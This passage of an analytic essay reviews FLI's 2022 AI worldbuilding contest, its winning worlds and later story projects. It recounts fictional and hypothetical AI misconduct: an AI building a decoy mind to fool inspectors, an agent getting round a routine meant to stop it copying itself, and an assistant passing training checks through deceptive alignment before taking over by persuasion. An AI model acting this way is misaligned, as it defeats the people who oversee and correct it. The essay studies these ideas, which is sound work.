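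A user called Czynski, the fiercest critic in the thread, had said that the rules describe "no takeoff at all", which the arithmetic refutes. Czynski's reply, that an eight-year doubling would still cause massive disruption, is harder to answer. China's economy grew at around 9% or 10% a year for three decades after 1980, and few things did more to change the balance of power. The balance could survive if AI gave every bloc the same growth at the same time, but that would take a remarkable coincidence or an agreement that the entrant would have to describe.

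Czynski also argued that the rules only make sense if many developers improve AI in small steps and borrow from each other, so that none gets far ahead. Czynski thought past progress didn't fit this pattern, because most of the important advances had come from DeepMind. That argument is less convincing now, since OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of the year.

Kokotajlo outlined a world that satisfies the letter of every rule but is nothing like the one the rules seem to describe. In it, the AGI already has every technology but releases them gradually, because people have asked it not to shock them. The US, the EU and China have no real power, but the AGI lets them make decisions because people want those governments to matter. More and more decisions also go to African and South American governments. He asked whether FLI would accept this.

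Jackson Wagner, who says in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that he was a contestant with no connection to FLI, thought Kokotajlo was already doing what the contest asked for. He suggested three more possibilities. AI might level off near human ability, though he considered this suspiciously convenient. A group of researchers might secretly control the AGI. Or 2045 might be one of the pleasant years before AI turns on people and causes a catastrophe in 2050. Wagner thought the last possibility quite likely but expected judges to mark it down for not being aspirational.

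Czynski rejected any scenario in which an AGI holds itself back, arguing that a second developer would soon build one with fewer inhibitions. Another commenter replied that the first AGI could quietly prevent this. One reader believed that AGI would arrive abruptly and be very hard to align, but intended to enter anyway and said the five-year gap had been "kind of trivial" to get past.

On 21 January 2022, FLI added a note to its announcement without changing any rules. It described the ground rules as assumptions meant to focus entrants on how people might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. On the podcast in February, Aguirre acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world. He said part of the entrants' job was to resolve it by working out which events and institutions had kept AGI under control.

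This is a fair assignment, but it makes some brake on AI nearly as compulsory as peace.

### "Easy mode"

Kokotajlo did not object to the rule that the future should be good, but he worried that writers would be tempted to meet it by setting all the background variables to convenient values. These variables, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a warning shot (an early accident that frightens people into action), partly determine whether the future goes well.

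He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The stories would have had a less infectious and less deadly virus, better masks, better vaccines and more obedient citizens. Policies based on those stories might have failed. For example, a government might have imposed a lockdown harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus.

Suppose, for example, that each infected person would in reality infect three others, but the stories assume two. A lockdown that prevents 60% of infections reduces the imagined figure to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. It reduces the real figure only to 1.2, so the outbreak keeps growing despite the hardship of the lockdown. Similarly, a treaty that pauses AI development for six months is excellent policy in a story where alignment takes three months, but may achieve little if alignment takes three years. The slowdown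 ending of *AI 2027* also depends on luck, because a short pause happens to be enough.

Kokotajlo proposed that FLI explain the problem to entrants and tell them that judges would grade harshly if a story seemed to be "playing on easy mode". Judges would consider the realism of background variables but not of actions. A writer could have governments do something extraordinarily difficult, because people can aim to do difficult things, but could not make alignment turn out to be simple. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who might later act on the winning entries.

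The organiser who replied agreed that the interesting stories are those in which things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. The note of 21 January doesn't include Kokotajlo's warning, but its question about how "we" might avoid disaster at least points towards actions.

His rule would have been hard to apply. Judges can penalise a convenient value only if they know what a realistic one is, and the people in this thread disagreed about takeoff by years. A judge who expected superintelligence within months of AGI would have had to fail every entry that followed the rules. FLI could have avoided this by adding a fifteenth question, asking entrants to list the facts in their world that nobody could have changed and estimate how likely each one was, so that readers could judge the settings for themselves. It could also have set difficult values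 itself, for instance with a ground rule that the first attempts at alignment fail, although fewer people might then have entered.

Wagner thought the easy-mode objection was fair but not devastating. He expected the contest to push people to say that alignment had been surprisingly easy. But he argued that a specific, improbable story is also a normal way to describe a goal. A company's plan to build a private rocket, win NASA contracts, learn to reuse its rockets and pay for Mars with satellite internet would once have sounded like science fiction. Wagner thought it mattered how improbable the story was. If AGI has a 30% chance of going well, it is fine to write about that outcome, but a story with a 0.001% chance may make readers think it is much likelier than it is. He suggested that FLI might balance the contest with another about how everything could go horribly wrong.

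But a start-up's founders can change their plan when a step fails, and they know which steps are uncertain. Kokotajlo complained that readers of a worldbuild wouldn't know which of its steps were uncertain.

Wagner later entered the contest, became a finalist, and applied the test to his own story. He admitted that people in it adopt prediction markets and other new institutions effortlessly, when in reality this would be a long shot and would take hard work from many people. By Kokotajlo's standard, this is a milder fault than assuming that alignment is easy, because people can choose to do the work. But a reader looking for a roadmap would not learn how to get the institutions adopted, which is the hardest part.

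### The charge of propaganda

Czynski thought the contest itself was harmful, writing that "a positive vision which is false is a lie," and criticized FLI's goals one by one. Czynski argued that making people feel positive about a misleading future does them no good, that fiction written to unrealistic rules is a bad source of policy, and that a search starting from false assumptions is a bad way to find collaborators. Czynski also considered it dishonest to look for futures that don't sound frightening in order to improve one's messaging, because any truly good future would be strange enough to frighten people today. This last point came from *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

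Wagner answered that the rules concern 2045, not the final state of civilisation. If people solve alignment, he said, they might well ask AGI to go slowly so that they can enjoy each improvement and get used to it. He also thought that an honest description of a strange but good future should sound good. Someone could truthfully tell the American founders that people now sit in front of machines all day and eat food from factories, but this could horrify them and give them the wrong idea about whether life had improved. Czynski denied that such a future must have an honest description that appeals to people now.

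Kokotajlo agreed with the charge of propaganda, provided that the constraints really were artificial and unrealistic. Wagner conceded that a good outcome matching all the details was unlikely, but said FLI had chosen a goal that most people could accept. Wagner argued that nobody in China would welcome a future that included their country's destruction, and that few people anywhere want an economy that doubles every two months. The entrants' job, Wagner said, was to find a plausible path to the goal. Kokotajlo replied that they now basically agreed. An organiser endorsed most of what Wagner had said and added that this contest was the first step in a larger programme that would include other sets of constraints.

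The charge is strongest where FLI meant to use the results for messaging. Entrants and judges knew that the rules required peace, but someone who watches a film based on a winning world will not see those rules and could mistake the film for a forecast, as many readers did with the title of *AI 2027*. The charge is weaker against the search for policy ideas, because FLI could test a proposal separately from the story it came in. For example, the merits of the fiduciary assistant don't depend on whether the world economy grows tenfold.

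Wagner also saw a danger that entrants would write what they guessed the judges would like. If the most realistic route to a good 2045 was one that FLI would be embarrassed to publish, such as a secret group of researchers running the world, entrants would write about cooperation between governments instead, even without a rule against secret groups.

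## The judging and the winning worlds of the FLI contest

Wagner expected entrants to write what the judges would like, but entrants had little guidance on what that was. FLI told them that worlds had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent, and that gaps in the timeline would count against them. But its summary of the contest leaves out who the judges were and how they weighed a likely world against a pleasant one.

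### From 500 registrations to eight winners

A total of 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries completed an entry. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research organisation that took part, put the number of registrations at about 500. If each registration was for one team, about seven in ten teams did not finish, though some people may have registered alone and later formed teams. Either way, the brief probably eliminated more entrants than the judges' first cut did. It asked for so much that people with little spare time would have struggled to finish, and those who thought the rules absurd had little reason to continue.

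The judges chose twenty finalists from the 144 entries. FLI published the finalists and gave the public about a month to comment on how realistic each world was and how much people would enjoy living in it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which had researchers among the finalists, expected the result on 15 June 2022, but FLI announced it on 30 June. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, described an extensive process of screening, reviewing and ranking, but did not explain what had separated the winner from the rest or how much the public's comments had counted.

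*To Light*, by Mako Yass, won first place. *Core Central*, by seven Cambridge academics, and *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Wagner and two teammates, shared second place. *Hall of Mirrors* and *Computing Counsel* were among the third-place winners. FLI later made podcast episodes about these five worlds and three others, and treats the eight as the contest's main winners. The Millennium Project's own entry finished in a fourth-place group.

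Guillaume Riesen, who hosted the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, gave the closest thing to a published reason for the ranking more than a year later. In the episode on *To Light*, he said its imaginative storytelling had stood out and called its transformation of the world one of the most complete among the entries. Those are good reasons to give a story a prize, but not to think it plausible.

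The judges' taste was at least predictable. Before the ranking, Wagner, an outsider who followed debates about AI risk, recommended six of the twenty finalists, including his own, and all six seem to have ended up among the eight. Six random picks would all do so about once in 1,400 tries. Wagner also urged his readers to send feedback to FLI, so his list may have helped his favourites a little.

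### Double prizes for teams of five

An entry required 23 years of plausible invented history, fiction, answers to policy questions, and a film or piece of music. Few people can do all of that alone, so FLI had good reason to favour teams. It also wanted people from different fields to work together, as they had at its 2019 summit.

The bonus was less generous than it sounds. If a team of five wins twice the prize and shares it equally, each member gets

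2 ÷ 5 = 40%

of what a lone winner would get. Someone with a 10% chance of winning alone would need the team's chance to be 25% before joining paid off. The bonus softened the cost of sharing but didn't make sharing profitable in itself, and the average team had only 2.4 members. Yass entered alone. *Peace Through Prophecy*, *Hall of Mirrors* and *Computing Counsel* each had a team of three, which left the Cambridge academics as the only one of the five large enough for the double prize.

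### To Light

Yass lives in Auckland and studied logic, computation and linguistics. He assumed that an AI system in training may quite suddenly start to set its own strategies and act on them, and that its makers won't get a second attempt if they have given it the wrong goals. Many readers of the rules had thought them incompatible with this assumption.

His solution is to frighten the world with evidence. Before anyone builds a powerful AI, researchers develop tools to find and decode how an AI stores its knowledge. They begin with facts that any capable system must hold, such as that the sky is above the ocean and both are blue, and work outwards from these. Once a powerful AI exists, they question the part of it that answers its own internal queries, because the part that talks to people may have learned to lie. They might ask whether there would still be humans in a hundred years if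 they gave the AI free access to the internet. If the AI predicts there would not be, they take the forecast to world leaders.

Yass called this a "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory", or "demoncatting" for short. In his world it leads every advanced AI laboratory to join an alliance and build one safe AGI together. Virtual reality helps them cooperate. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, using ordinary-looking glasses, and Yass hoped that rivals who were practically in the same room all day would find it hard to run an arms race.

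Dove-shaped drones then hand out a free pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can move their minds into a more durable form. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources and has an excellent financial adviser. The AGI, whose goals match people's, returns control to humanity and merges with it. The main remaining problem is that some people refuse the pill and die.

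By Kokotajlo's standard this is better than most hopeful stories, because people decide to look for a warning shot and prepare the tools in advance, rather than getting one by luck. The convenient assumption is that anyone could read an AI's knowledge this way.

Yass himself pointed out a worse problem. An AI that expects an inspection could build a large decoy mind that sincerely believes it loves humanity, while hiding a small part that waits until nobody is watching. Researchers would decode the decoy and find nothing wrong. He had accidentally implied in his entry that the test could certify an AI as safe, and FLI let him correct this.

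The test could still do what his story needs. Suppose it exposes a dangerous AI only 30% of the time, and laboratories apply it to five dangerous systems that they built independently. The chance that it exposes at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

That is enough to alarm a government. But on average three or four of the five would pass, so a government that treated a pass as proof of safety would release them.

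### Core Central

*Core Central* has one AGI for the whole planet, arranged like an octopus, whose arms contain much of its nervous system. The central part runs on a supercomputer under Antarctica. Signals cross the world slowly compared with the AGI's thinking, so regional branches act largely on their own. People usually deal with friendly "avatars", who work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. Countries that let the system into their administration do better than their neighbours, and by 2043 every government has done so. The story ends in 2045, just before a vote on merging all countries into one.

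CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls the world *Meraki* and lists the team as Jessica Bland, John Burden, Beba Cibralic, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Henry Shevlin. Some had thought of entering alone or in smaller groups before Mani, who studies how to communicate risk, brought them together. Burden and Shevlin described the process in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on their world. Each person first worked on their own part, and then the team tried to make the parts fit. They disagreed about what good AI would look like, and for a long time they enjoyed their meetings so much that they got little written, until the deadline forced them to write.

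Shevlin thought having many authors made the world more realistic, because the story was partly random and had no single clean plot. People in this world do still argue about privacy, secession and whether a government can measure human wellbeing. But a group can settle its differences by including something for everyone, which may make a world messy without making it likely. Mani said the team worried that a single system would treat every region alike, and she described the regional branches as their answer. The branches are sensible, but they also let the team keep a centralised system while including the objection to it.

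Safety in *Core Central* depends on "intent analysis", a way of finding out what an AI plans to do before it acts. Burden explained why the plan matters as well as the goal. An AI that removes unlicensed music from the internet has a harmless goal, but its owners would want to know if it also intended to delete the songs from people's memories. He admitted that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions, and that nobody could yet describe the technique in detail. The Preservation and Alignment Organisation, which has about 10,000 human staff, watches for branches that become misaligned. Burden pointed out that it can only keep an aligned AI aligned. The original alignment, on which the rest of the story depends, happens offstage after a large increase in research funding from the late 2020s.

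### Peace Through Prophecy

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), Wagner wrote *Peace Through Prophecy* with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Its premise is that today's governments would fail to manage AI, as many failed to manage COVID, so they have to improve first.

The improvement starts by accident in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Some of them also try AI-assisted policy analysis and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The experiments work, and other countries copy them to keep up. Eventually the US Congress stops passing ordinary laws and instead debates an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise the index, and laws with a favourable forecast pass automatically, within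 some basic limits.

The "Flash Crash War" happens in 2038, when Chinese and American military AIs misread each other's manoeuvres in the South China Sea and recommend a more aggressive posture. Each side's systems interpret the other's response as a threat, and for about a day both countries believe they are being invaded, until diplomats calm the situation. Two years later, the Delhi Accords merge the leading AI projects into one international effort and suppress advanced research outside it. Wagner (2023), in *FLI podcast series Imagine A World*, gave another reason for the powers to cooperate. When nobody can tell who will win from AI, each has reason to choose rules that would be fair to the loser.

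The world in the story is lucky that its reforms succeed and spread before the crisis, and that the crisis is terrifying but almost harmless. Had the war come in 2028, governments would have met it with their old institutions. Wagner said he didn't expect the real world to be so lucky, and that nobody should take his story or any other entry as a sign that alignment will work itself out. In the story's 2045, the international project has released only slightly superhuman systems, under strict limits, and people still don't know how to align anything much stronger. The story meets the rule that the future looks bright partly because it ends before the most dangerous step.

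### Hall of Mirrors

Michael Vassar, a former president of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied most of the vision for *Hall of Mirrors*. Bryce Hidysmith wrote its fiction and music, and Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, helped edit it. In their 2045, the only AGI is Siren, which DeepMind built and keeps in quarantine. Siren composes music and has written a few books on approved subjects. DeepMind screens the people who work with it and monitors even those who only listen to its music.

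Lesser AI systems have transformed everything else. They could replace nearly all office workers but mostly don't, for political reasons. People spend the working day on office politics and recover with AI therapists. Each person lives in a media bubble that AI tailors to them, and people in different bubbles no longer agree on what is real. In America, four large companies are almost the only organisations that can still carry out large projects. Records of wealth have become so unreliable that start-ups buy lists of rich people from kidnappers.

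FLI's rules say the world must not be dystopian. In Vassar's world, hundreds of millions of people are stuck in pornographic fantasies under the control of AI, but most people live comfortably. Energy is nearly free, children learn at least four times as fast as they do now, and life expectancy in China is well over a hundred. The judges gave this world a prize, which shows that they read "aspirational" loosely enough to include a future that is better than the present in many measurable ways but that many readers wouldn't choose.

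Some of its limits on AI already look wrong. Vassar made Siren the only AI in 2045 that could do important original mathematics, but real AI systems were solving famous open problems by 2026.

### The other four winners

Three friends in a weekly art club created *Computing Counsel*. In their world, every person has a group of AI advisers who care about that person's wishes and were built to need a human at the centre. AI-generated entertainment becomes so well fitted to each viewer that some people can't stop watching, and a movement of "neo-ascetics" forms to resist it. By 2045 most people regard their advisers as persons.

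In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, Mark L, the team's machine-learning expert, explained how they wrote their entry. He began with the two stories set in 2045, and then he and a teammate thought of events that could have led to them. Kokotajlo objects to this backward method, but the brief made it an easy choice. The art club then read the draft, and Mark removed the parts that seemed particularly implausible, much as writers did at AI Impacts' workshops. He didn't accept every objection. Some members said people would never use technology to remove their sexual desire, but he kept the idea because he thought loneliness might change their minds. He also placed the backlash against AI art a year or two later than it came, and told the Future of Life Institute that he had failed to imagine how strong the feelings would be.

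A Kenyan team described digital nations, communities with their own institutions but no territory. In their story, today's methods of building AI stall, and AGI arrives instead as "digital people" modelled on the brain, whom humans raise much like children. Digital people dislike improving their own minds, or can only think at a fixed maximum speed. Wagner noted that the story needs such limits because even human-level AGI might otherwise set off explosive growth. This is a clear case of writers setting a background variable to keep the world recognisable.

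Academics at the University of Bristol and their teammates imagined a world where AGI is big, expensive and awkward to use. It is heavily regulated, and people go to special places to consult it, rather like an oracle. Most manual jobs disappear, and countries that still want to fight each other do so in a virtual arena. The eighth winner was an activist, left-wing utopia in which citizens chosen by lot govern and AI lets people talk to animals. The entry included a four-page comic.

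### What the rules required and what the writers chose

The table compares the five winners that placed highest or left the fullest account of how their AI worked.

| World | Number of AGIs | Pace of AI | What kept AGI safe | What alarmed people | New institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | One, which merges with humanity | Sudden at the end | A worldwide alliance inspects and builds it | An AI's own forecast of human extinction | The alliance |
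| *Core Central* | One, with many branches | AGI by 2040 | People examine its plans before it acts | Several runaway AIs | Preservation and Alignment Organisation |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | A few, in one international project | Steady | Strict limits, and no rival research | A one-day military panic | Lawmaking by prediction market |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | One, in quarantine | Slow, for lack of money and computing | Its makers let almost nothing out | Nothing, since few people can tell it from other AI | Therapy with drugs to settle disputes, first in prisons |
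| *Computing Counsel* | Many | Gradual | AIs need a person at the centre | Lost jobs and addictive art | Personal groups of AI advisers |

FLI's questions required every entrant to supply a safety measure and a new institution, so the number of AGIs, which FLI left open, is more informative. In the four top-placed worlds, the most powerful AI ends up in one place, although the entrants disagreed about almost everything else. Yass, Wagner, Vassar and the Cambridge team had all spent years around arguments about AI risk, in which rival AGIs are a standard danger. Burden himself gave this danger as a reason, saying that two AGIs that both wanted to help humanity might still fight over a slight difference in how to do it. The art club and the Kenyan team imagined many AIs and gave them a character that made rivalry less dangerous.

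The writers also chose to include the alarms. No ground rule mentions an accident or a scare, but three of these five worlds have one that leads governments to cooperate or researchers to take control seriously. FLI did ask how each world had avoided an arms race, and a scare is probably the quickest believable answer. Kokotajlo had listed the chance of a warning shot among the variables that writers would be tempted to set conveniently. In *Core Central* and *Peace Through Prophecy*, the scare comes early enough, does little lasting harm and teaches the right lesson, and it seems unlikely that an accident would do all three.

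The writers stretched other rules. The contest required a steady balance among the great powers, but the American state withers in *Hall of Mirrors*, and in *Core Central* the great powers are about to vote themselves out of existence. This did not hurt either team's result much.

It is unclear whether the judges preferred centralised worlds or simply received many of them, because FLI's summary has no breakdown of the 124 entries that missed the shortlist, and the finalists outside the eight winners are a small sample of the rest. The Millennium Project's team had more experience of professional forecasting than most of the people who beat it, and its video had drawn over 1,000 visits and 100 likes, so neither expertise nor an audience was enough. FLI had hoped to meet people outside its network. The contest brought it the Kenyan team, the Bristol academics and the art club, though Mark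 L thought he had seen the announcement on a forum for alignment researchers. But first place and both second places went to people who already knew the subject well.

### What entrants said about the rules

Yass entered because other people had said the rules were impossible to satisfy. He thought their argument was good but had gaps, and that an idea that exploited those gaps would surprise people. The difficulty he saw was that AGI might arrive suddenly and overwhelm everyone, so he needed a way for it to be safe almost from the start.

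Vassar had the opposite difficulty. He called safe AGI on the contest's schedule "extremely contrived". In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on his world, he said his best guess was that people would survive because AGI would progress more slowly. He thought the system he described was more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80%, to fall apart before reaching the 2045 he depicted. He tried to avoid any single assumption with a probability below about 10%. Two independent assumptions at 10% would together have only a 1% chance, so most of his must have been much more likely than 10%.

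The contest required AGI to exist by 2040. One winner thought this was too early, and another thought the rule allowed for too calm an aftermath. Both men followed the rule, but neither expected safe AGI around 2040, so their worlds are not forecasts of it.

The requirement that the future be desirable also changed plots. Yass found it very hard to write an outcome that everyone would accept, and he said this led him to the idea of an AGI that receives control and hands it straight back. Mani told the Future of Life Institute that some of her colleagues, whose job was to think about catastrophes, had hardly ever tried to imagine a good future with AI. The team held back its optimism for much of the process and relaxed only later. This is some evidence that the contest led people to write hopeful futures they would not have written otherwise, and it partly answers the suspicion that only optimists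 would enter.

### What entrants left out

Entrants also thought about who would read their work. Vassar's original plan for *Hall of Mirrors* included an American coup. In the 2032 election, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez running against Donald Trump, mainstream Democrats would allow blatant fraud to make the comedian Jon Stewart president. Franklin thought this was too political and controversial, so the team dropped it, but they kept a luxury war-themed amusement park run by the Taliban. Vassar still considered something like the coup realistic. He said part of Franklin's role was to discuss what he could "get away with".

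Yass left out some of the worst risks for a different reason. He thought it irresponsible to discuss them in a work meant for the public, so he described them separately for readers who knew the field. He also depicted an international convention agreeing, after a week of relaxed discussion, on how to combine the wishes of all humanity. He didn't believe this and laughed when he reread it, but he feared that predicting endless quarrelling might help cause it. His concern for the audience therefore changed his political forecast in the direction that FLI's messaging would have favoured.

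The format also distorted some of the worlds for anyone who read only the required stories. Stories needed conflict, so Yass wrote about the people who refuse his life-extending pill. He told the Future of Life Institute that very few people in his world would live that way and that he had never really made this clear. Mark L thought he had not adequately explained one of the biggest changes in his world, that people now socialise in groups of perhaps 20 to 100 friends.

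### After the prizes

The main result was the podcast *Imagine A World*. The Future of Life Institute released its eight episodes between 5 September and 17 October 2023, more than a year after the awards. Riesen interviewed members of each team, asked listeners whether they would want to live in these worlds, and repeated in every episode that FLI did not endorse them. The disclaimer somewhat weakens the charge of propaganda, as do the interviews, in which several winners explained how unlikely their worlds were.

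News of the prizes spread partly through the winners' organisations, such as CSER and the Millennium Project, which both announced their results on the day. On one podcast site, the interview about *To Light* shows 78 plays and the one about *Computing Counsel* 284, not counting listeners on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube.

FLI had considered making fiction with screenwriters from the winning worlds, but instead it helped launch another contest. On 8 June 2022, before FLI had announced the winners, Aguirre appeared on a panel about new visions of the future organised by Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that works with screenwriters. The group then opened the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East as partners. Jones called this very much a follow-up. Entrants were to write the pilot of a television series set in a future that most people would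 like to live in, and to explain along the way how the world got there. The brief came from the first contest, but entrants had to invent their own future rather than use a winning world.

FLI had also wanted policy ideas, but it describes the follow-up as the podcast and other media work, and it doesn't credit any policy to the winning worlds. The 2019 summit had at least led to two papers on AI loyalty. Mani said that in her own field, people who ran pandemic exercises before COVID had produced plenty of recommendations that governments often never adopted.

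Some entrants came away with ideas. Yass said that before the contest he saw no solution to the rivalry between states and could only hope that the AI companies would behave well. The prize prompted him to look for a solution, and he found a possible one, though he didn't guarantee that it would work. Wagner argued for prediction markets and other experiments in government both before and after the contest.

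## Projects that asked for danger, for hope or for neither

FLI's 2022 contest required a bright future, so its entries can't show whether people would have imagined one without being told to. In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp set out to write about failure, and in 2024 FLI asked for warnings. Also in 2024, two departments at Iowa State University let their students choose the tone. In 2026 a programme called Existential Hope asked for hope, as FLI had in 2022.

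### Failure stories at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people who want to try AI safety research into teams for a few months. In 2023 Karl von Wendt, a German writer, led a team whose task was to write specific stories about AI getting out of control. The project was partly inspired by the claim that the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* had changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war. The team wanted to make people aware of a danger and said the stories were not predictions.

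*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023) describes how von Wendt, five team members and six outside collaborators started from earlier stories and attempts to classify the risks. They drew up criteria and scenarios, turned these into a map of "paths to failure", and chose two paths to write out in full. AI Impacts, by comparison, had no systematic method for choosing its scenarios.

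The map, which O’Connell, Ishan and colleagues published in *Paths to failure*, asks whether AIs act on their own or together with people, and whether one of them dominates. This gives four situations:

- People use many AIs and nobody dominates, as today.
- Many AIs act on their own, and people gradually lose control of the whole system.
- One company or state uses AI to dominate the world, perhaps permanently.
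- One AI dominates the world by itself and probably destroys humanity.

The team believed that the other three situations would eventually turn into the fourth. Human rivals cooperate because each has skills the other lacks and can't easily acquire. An AI that keeps improving itself could learn everything a weaker rival knows, and would then gain nothing by cooperating. If a company dominated instead, its managers would rely on the AI more and more until they were figureheads, which the team called "takeover from within". This argument holds only if AIs improve at different speeds and don't meet a practical limit. If every AI has to wait for the same scarce chips, a weaker one that owns some of them still has something to trade.

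The team also assumed that people will lose control of AI before they learn how to give it a provably beneficial goal, and that a catastrophe would probably follow. Because the team settled on this ending before thinking of any plots, the stories can show how people might lose control but can't test whether they would. FLI's 2022 entrants started from the opposite assumption and had to explain how people had kept AGI safe.

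The first story was von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues' *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (2023). Volunteers build an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions to raise its average score on a set of tests. One of them worries that it might copy itself, so they add a routine to prevent this. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug and gets round it with help from another model. Its copies spread across the internet, and attempts to delete them leave behind the ones that hide best. The copies fight over servers, and supply chains collapse. The strongest agent then wins people over by restoring order and ends up in control of most technical infrastructure. It says it wants the best possible future for humanity, but safety experts suspect that it is still trying to raise its test score.

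Kokotajlo liked the story but thought that the best AGIs would always be in the big labs, and that the open-source models of the time weren't clever enough to start such a process. Von Wendt agreed. The team had picked this plot because few people had described it and because it showed that open-source AI could be dangerous too, not because it was the most likely. That is a sensible way to fill gaps in a collection, but it makes the collection unsuitable for counting how often a theme comes up, since writers will have avoided the common ones.

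Von Wendt promised that the next story would be more "mainstream", and *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* appeared two weeks later. In 2026 a company called MegaAI trains a personal assistant, Friendlyface. Three other AIs judge each decision it makes during training, one on whether it is legal, one on whether it is healthy for the user, and one on whether the user would be glad of it afterwards. Friendlyface passes every test. The company's safety team warns that an AI with some other goal would also pass, because it would know that failing means retraining. This is called deceptive alignment. The managers fear a rival's launch and will release Friendlyface unless the team proves within four weeks that it is deceiving them.

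The trouble with this bargain is that a clean result means little when the tests are weak. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that Friendlyface is deceptive, and that four weeks of tests would expose a deceptive AI 20% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that it is deceptive is still

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

After the company launches, users adore the assistant, competitors lose data and staff without explanation, and the company fires the new head of its safety team when documents appear that seem to show he was working for a rival. A year later the board members mostly carry out Friendlyface's suggestions, and the company is building far more data centres than its services need, for a purpose nobody knows.

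Readers of LessWrong reviewed the story. Kokotajlo found it more realistic than the first and thought a takeover by persuasion much more likely than most people believe. He mainly criticized it for leaving out hacking and AI's part in speeding up AI research. He suggested adding a few paragraphs to explain that Friendlyface is a series of models and that it does more and more of the work of improving itself. The team added a few lines of dialogue in which the finance chief remarks that earlier versions of Friendlyface had developed the improvements in the current one. These lines acknowledge the self-improvement, but the team left the plot unchanged, even though an AI that improves itself should change the pace of everything that follows.

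Other readers argued about the ending. One complained that they couldn't decide whether the outcome was bad because the story never reveals Friendlyface's goal. Another saw no reason why people had to die. A member of the team replied that a superintelligence with a random goal would very likely turn the Earth into computing machinery, because more intelligence helps with any goal. The reader answered that Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's resources and that its heat makes it a poor place for computers. The team hadn't discussed its idea thoroughly during the project, so the story only hints at it. Harris's 2021 story also left out the step that readers most needed to see.

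The longest argument was about the assumption that alignment would come too late. One commenter imagined a chain in which each generation of AI aligns the next. If every step makes the AI 50% more capable and shifts its values by 0.1%, then after 32 steps it is roughly 430,000 times as capable and its values have shifted by only about 3%. Another commenter replied that small shifts become large when they compound. The result does depend heavily on the size of the shift. If each generation kept 98% of the previous one's values, only about half would remain after 32 steps. The two readers disagreed about a background variable, so no edit to the story could have settled the argument.

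### Superintelligence Imagined

Two years after asking for bright futures, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited people in *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) to answer a question for an audience of their choice: "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" FLI said in the brief that if people build agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control by default. The brief therefore gave little help to entrants who thought superintelligence would probably be harmless. FLI listed some arguments against the danger, but only as objections that a sceptical audience might raise and that entrants might want to answer.

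Entrants had from 31 May to 31 August and could use any medium they could put online. They could work alone or in teams, and could use AI if they disclosed where. FLI suggested that they research their audience, test a prototype on it and use the feedback. A film-maker who followed this advice would learn whether viewers had understood and cared, whereas a writer at an AI Impacts workshop learned from colleagues whether a step in the story was believable.

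Nine judges scored more than 180 submissions on three criteria. The most important was how well the work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, and FLI warned that a work that was weak on this was very unlikely to win. Judges also considered scientific accuracy and plausibility, and whether the work could reach many people in many settings. FLI wanted plausibility because an unrealistic danger is unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. This gives entrants more reason to avoid what would seem silly to viewers than to avoid mistakes they wouldn't notice.

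The judges' backgrounds fit these criteria. Several worked in communications, including FLI's communications director, and others in AI ethics, compliance or art. None of their biographies mentions forecasting. Their published remarks are mostly about length, clarity and production. One judge struggled to stay engaged through an 80-minute animated guide, and another thought a 34-minute film should have been 10 or 15 minutes long.

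FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000 but was so impressed by the judges' favourite that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000.

| Winner | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* (grand prize) | Short film | Television writers try to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season |
| *6 Magazine Covers from the Future* | Posters and website | Future news of superintelligence and its dangers, with works cited |
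| *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio* | Video | An interview that explains misuse, misalignment and loss of control |
| *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* | Video | An explanation for young people, with Lego animation and sketches |
| *The Great Plan* | Multimedia story | A president announces a plan that nobody may question |
| *ZARA MARS* | Graphic novel | In 2052 a captain flying home from Mars discusses AI with her ship's superintelligence |

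Just three of the six show a future directly, and two only explain the subject. The sixth, *Writing Doom* by the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd, fits neither group. Its characters in effect hold a vignette workshop, working out how and why a superintelligence would be an antagonist with help from a newcomer who has a doctorate in machine learning. This lets Shepherd have characters raise the audience's doubts and answer them, though she also chose which doubts to include.

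Seven more entries received honourable mentions without money. One was *Ctrl+Cmd*, a video game by a team from the Philippines, in which the player runs an AI company and tries to balance its progress against the effects on society. Justin Liang, a judge who manages compliance at Google, enjoyed it but was confused that nearly every technical advance seemed to reduce the game's score for benefit to humanity. He was questioning the realism of a rule of the imagined world, not of an event in it. The designers may believe that progress does harm, or they may have built the game to suit a contest about risk. Beatrice Erkers, who directs Existential Hope and was also a judge, praised the short story *Beyond Control* for having some hope at the end.

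### Game worlds at Iowa State

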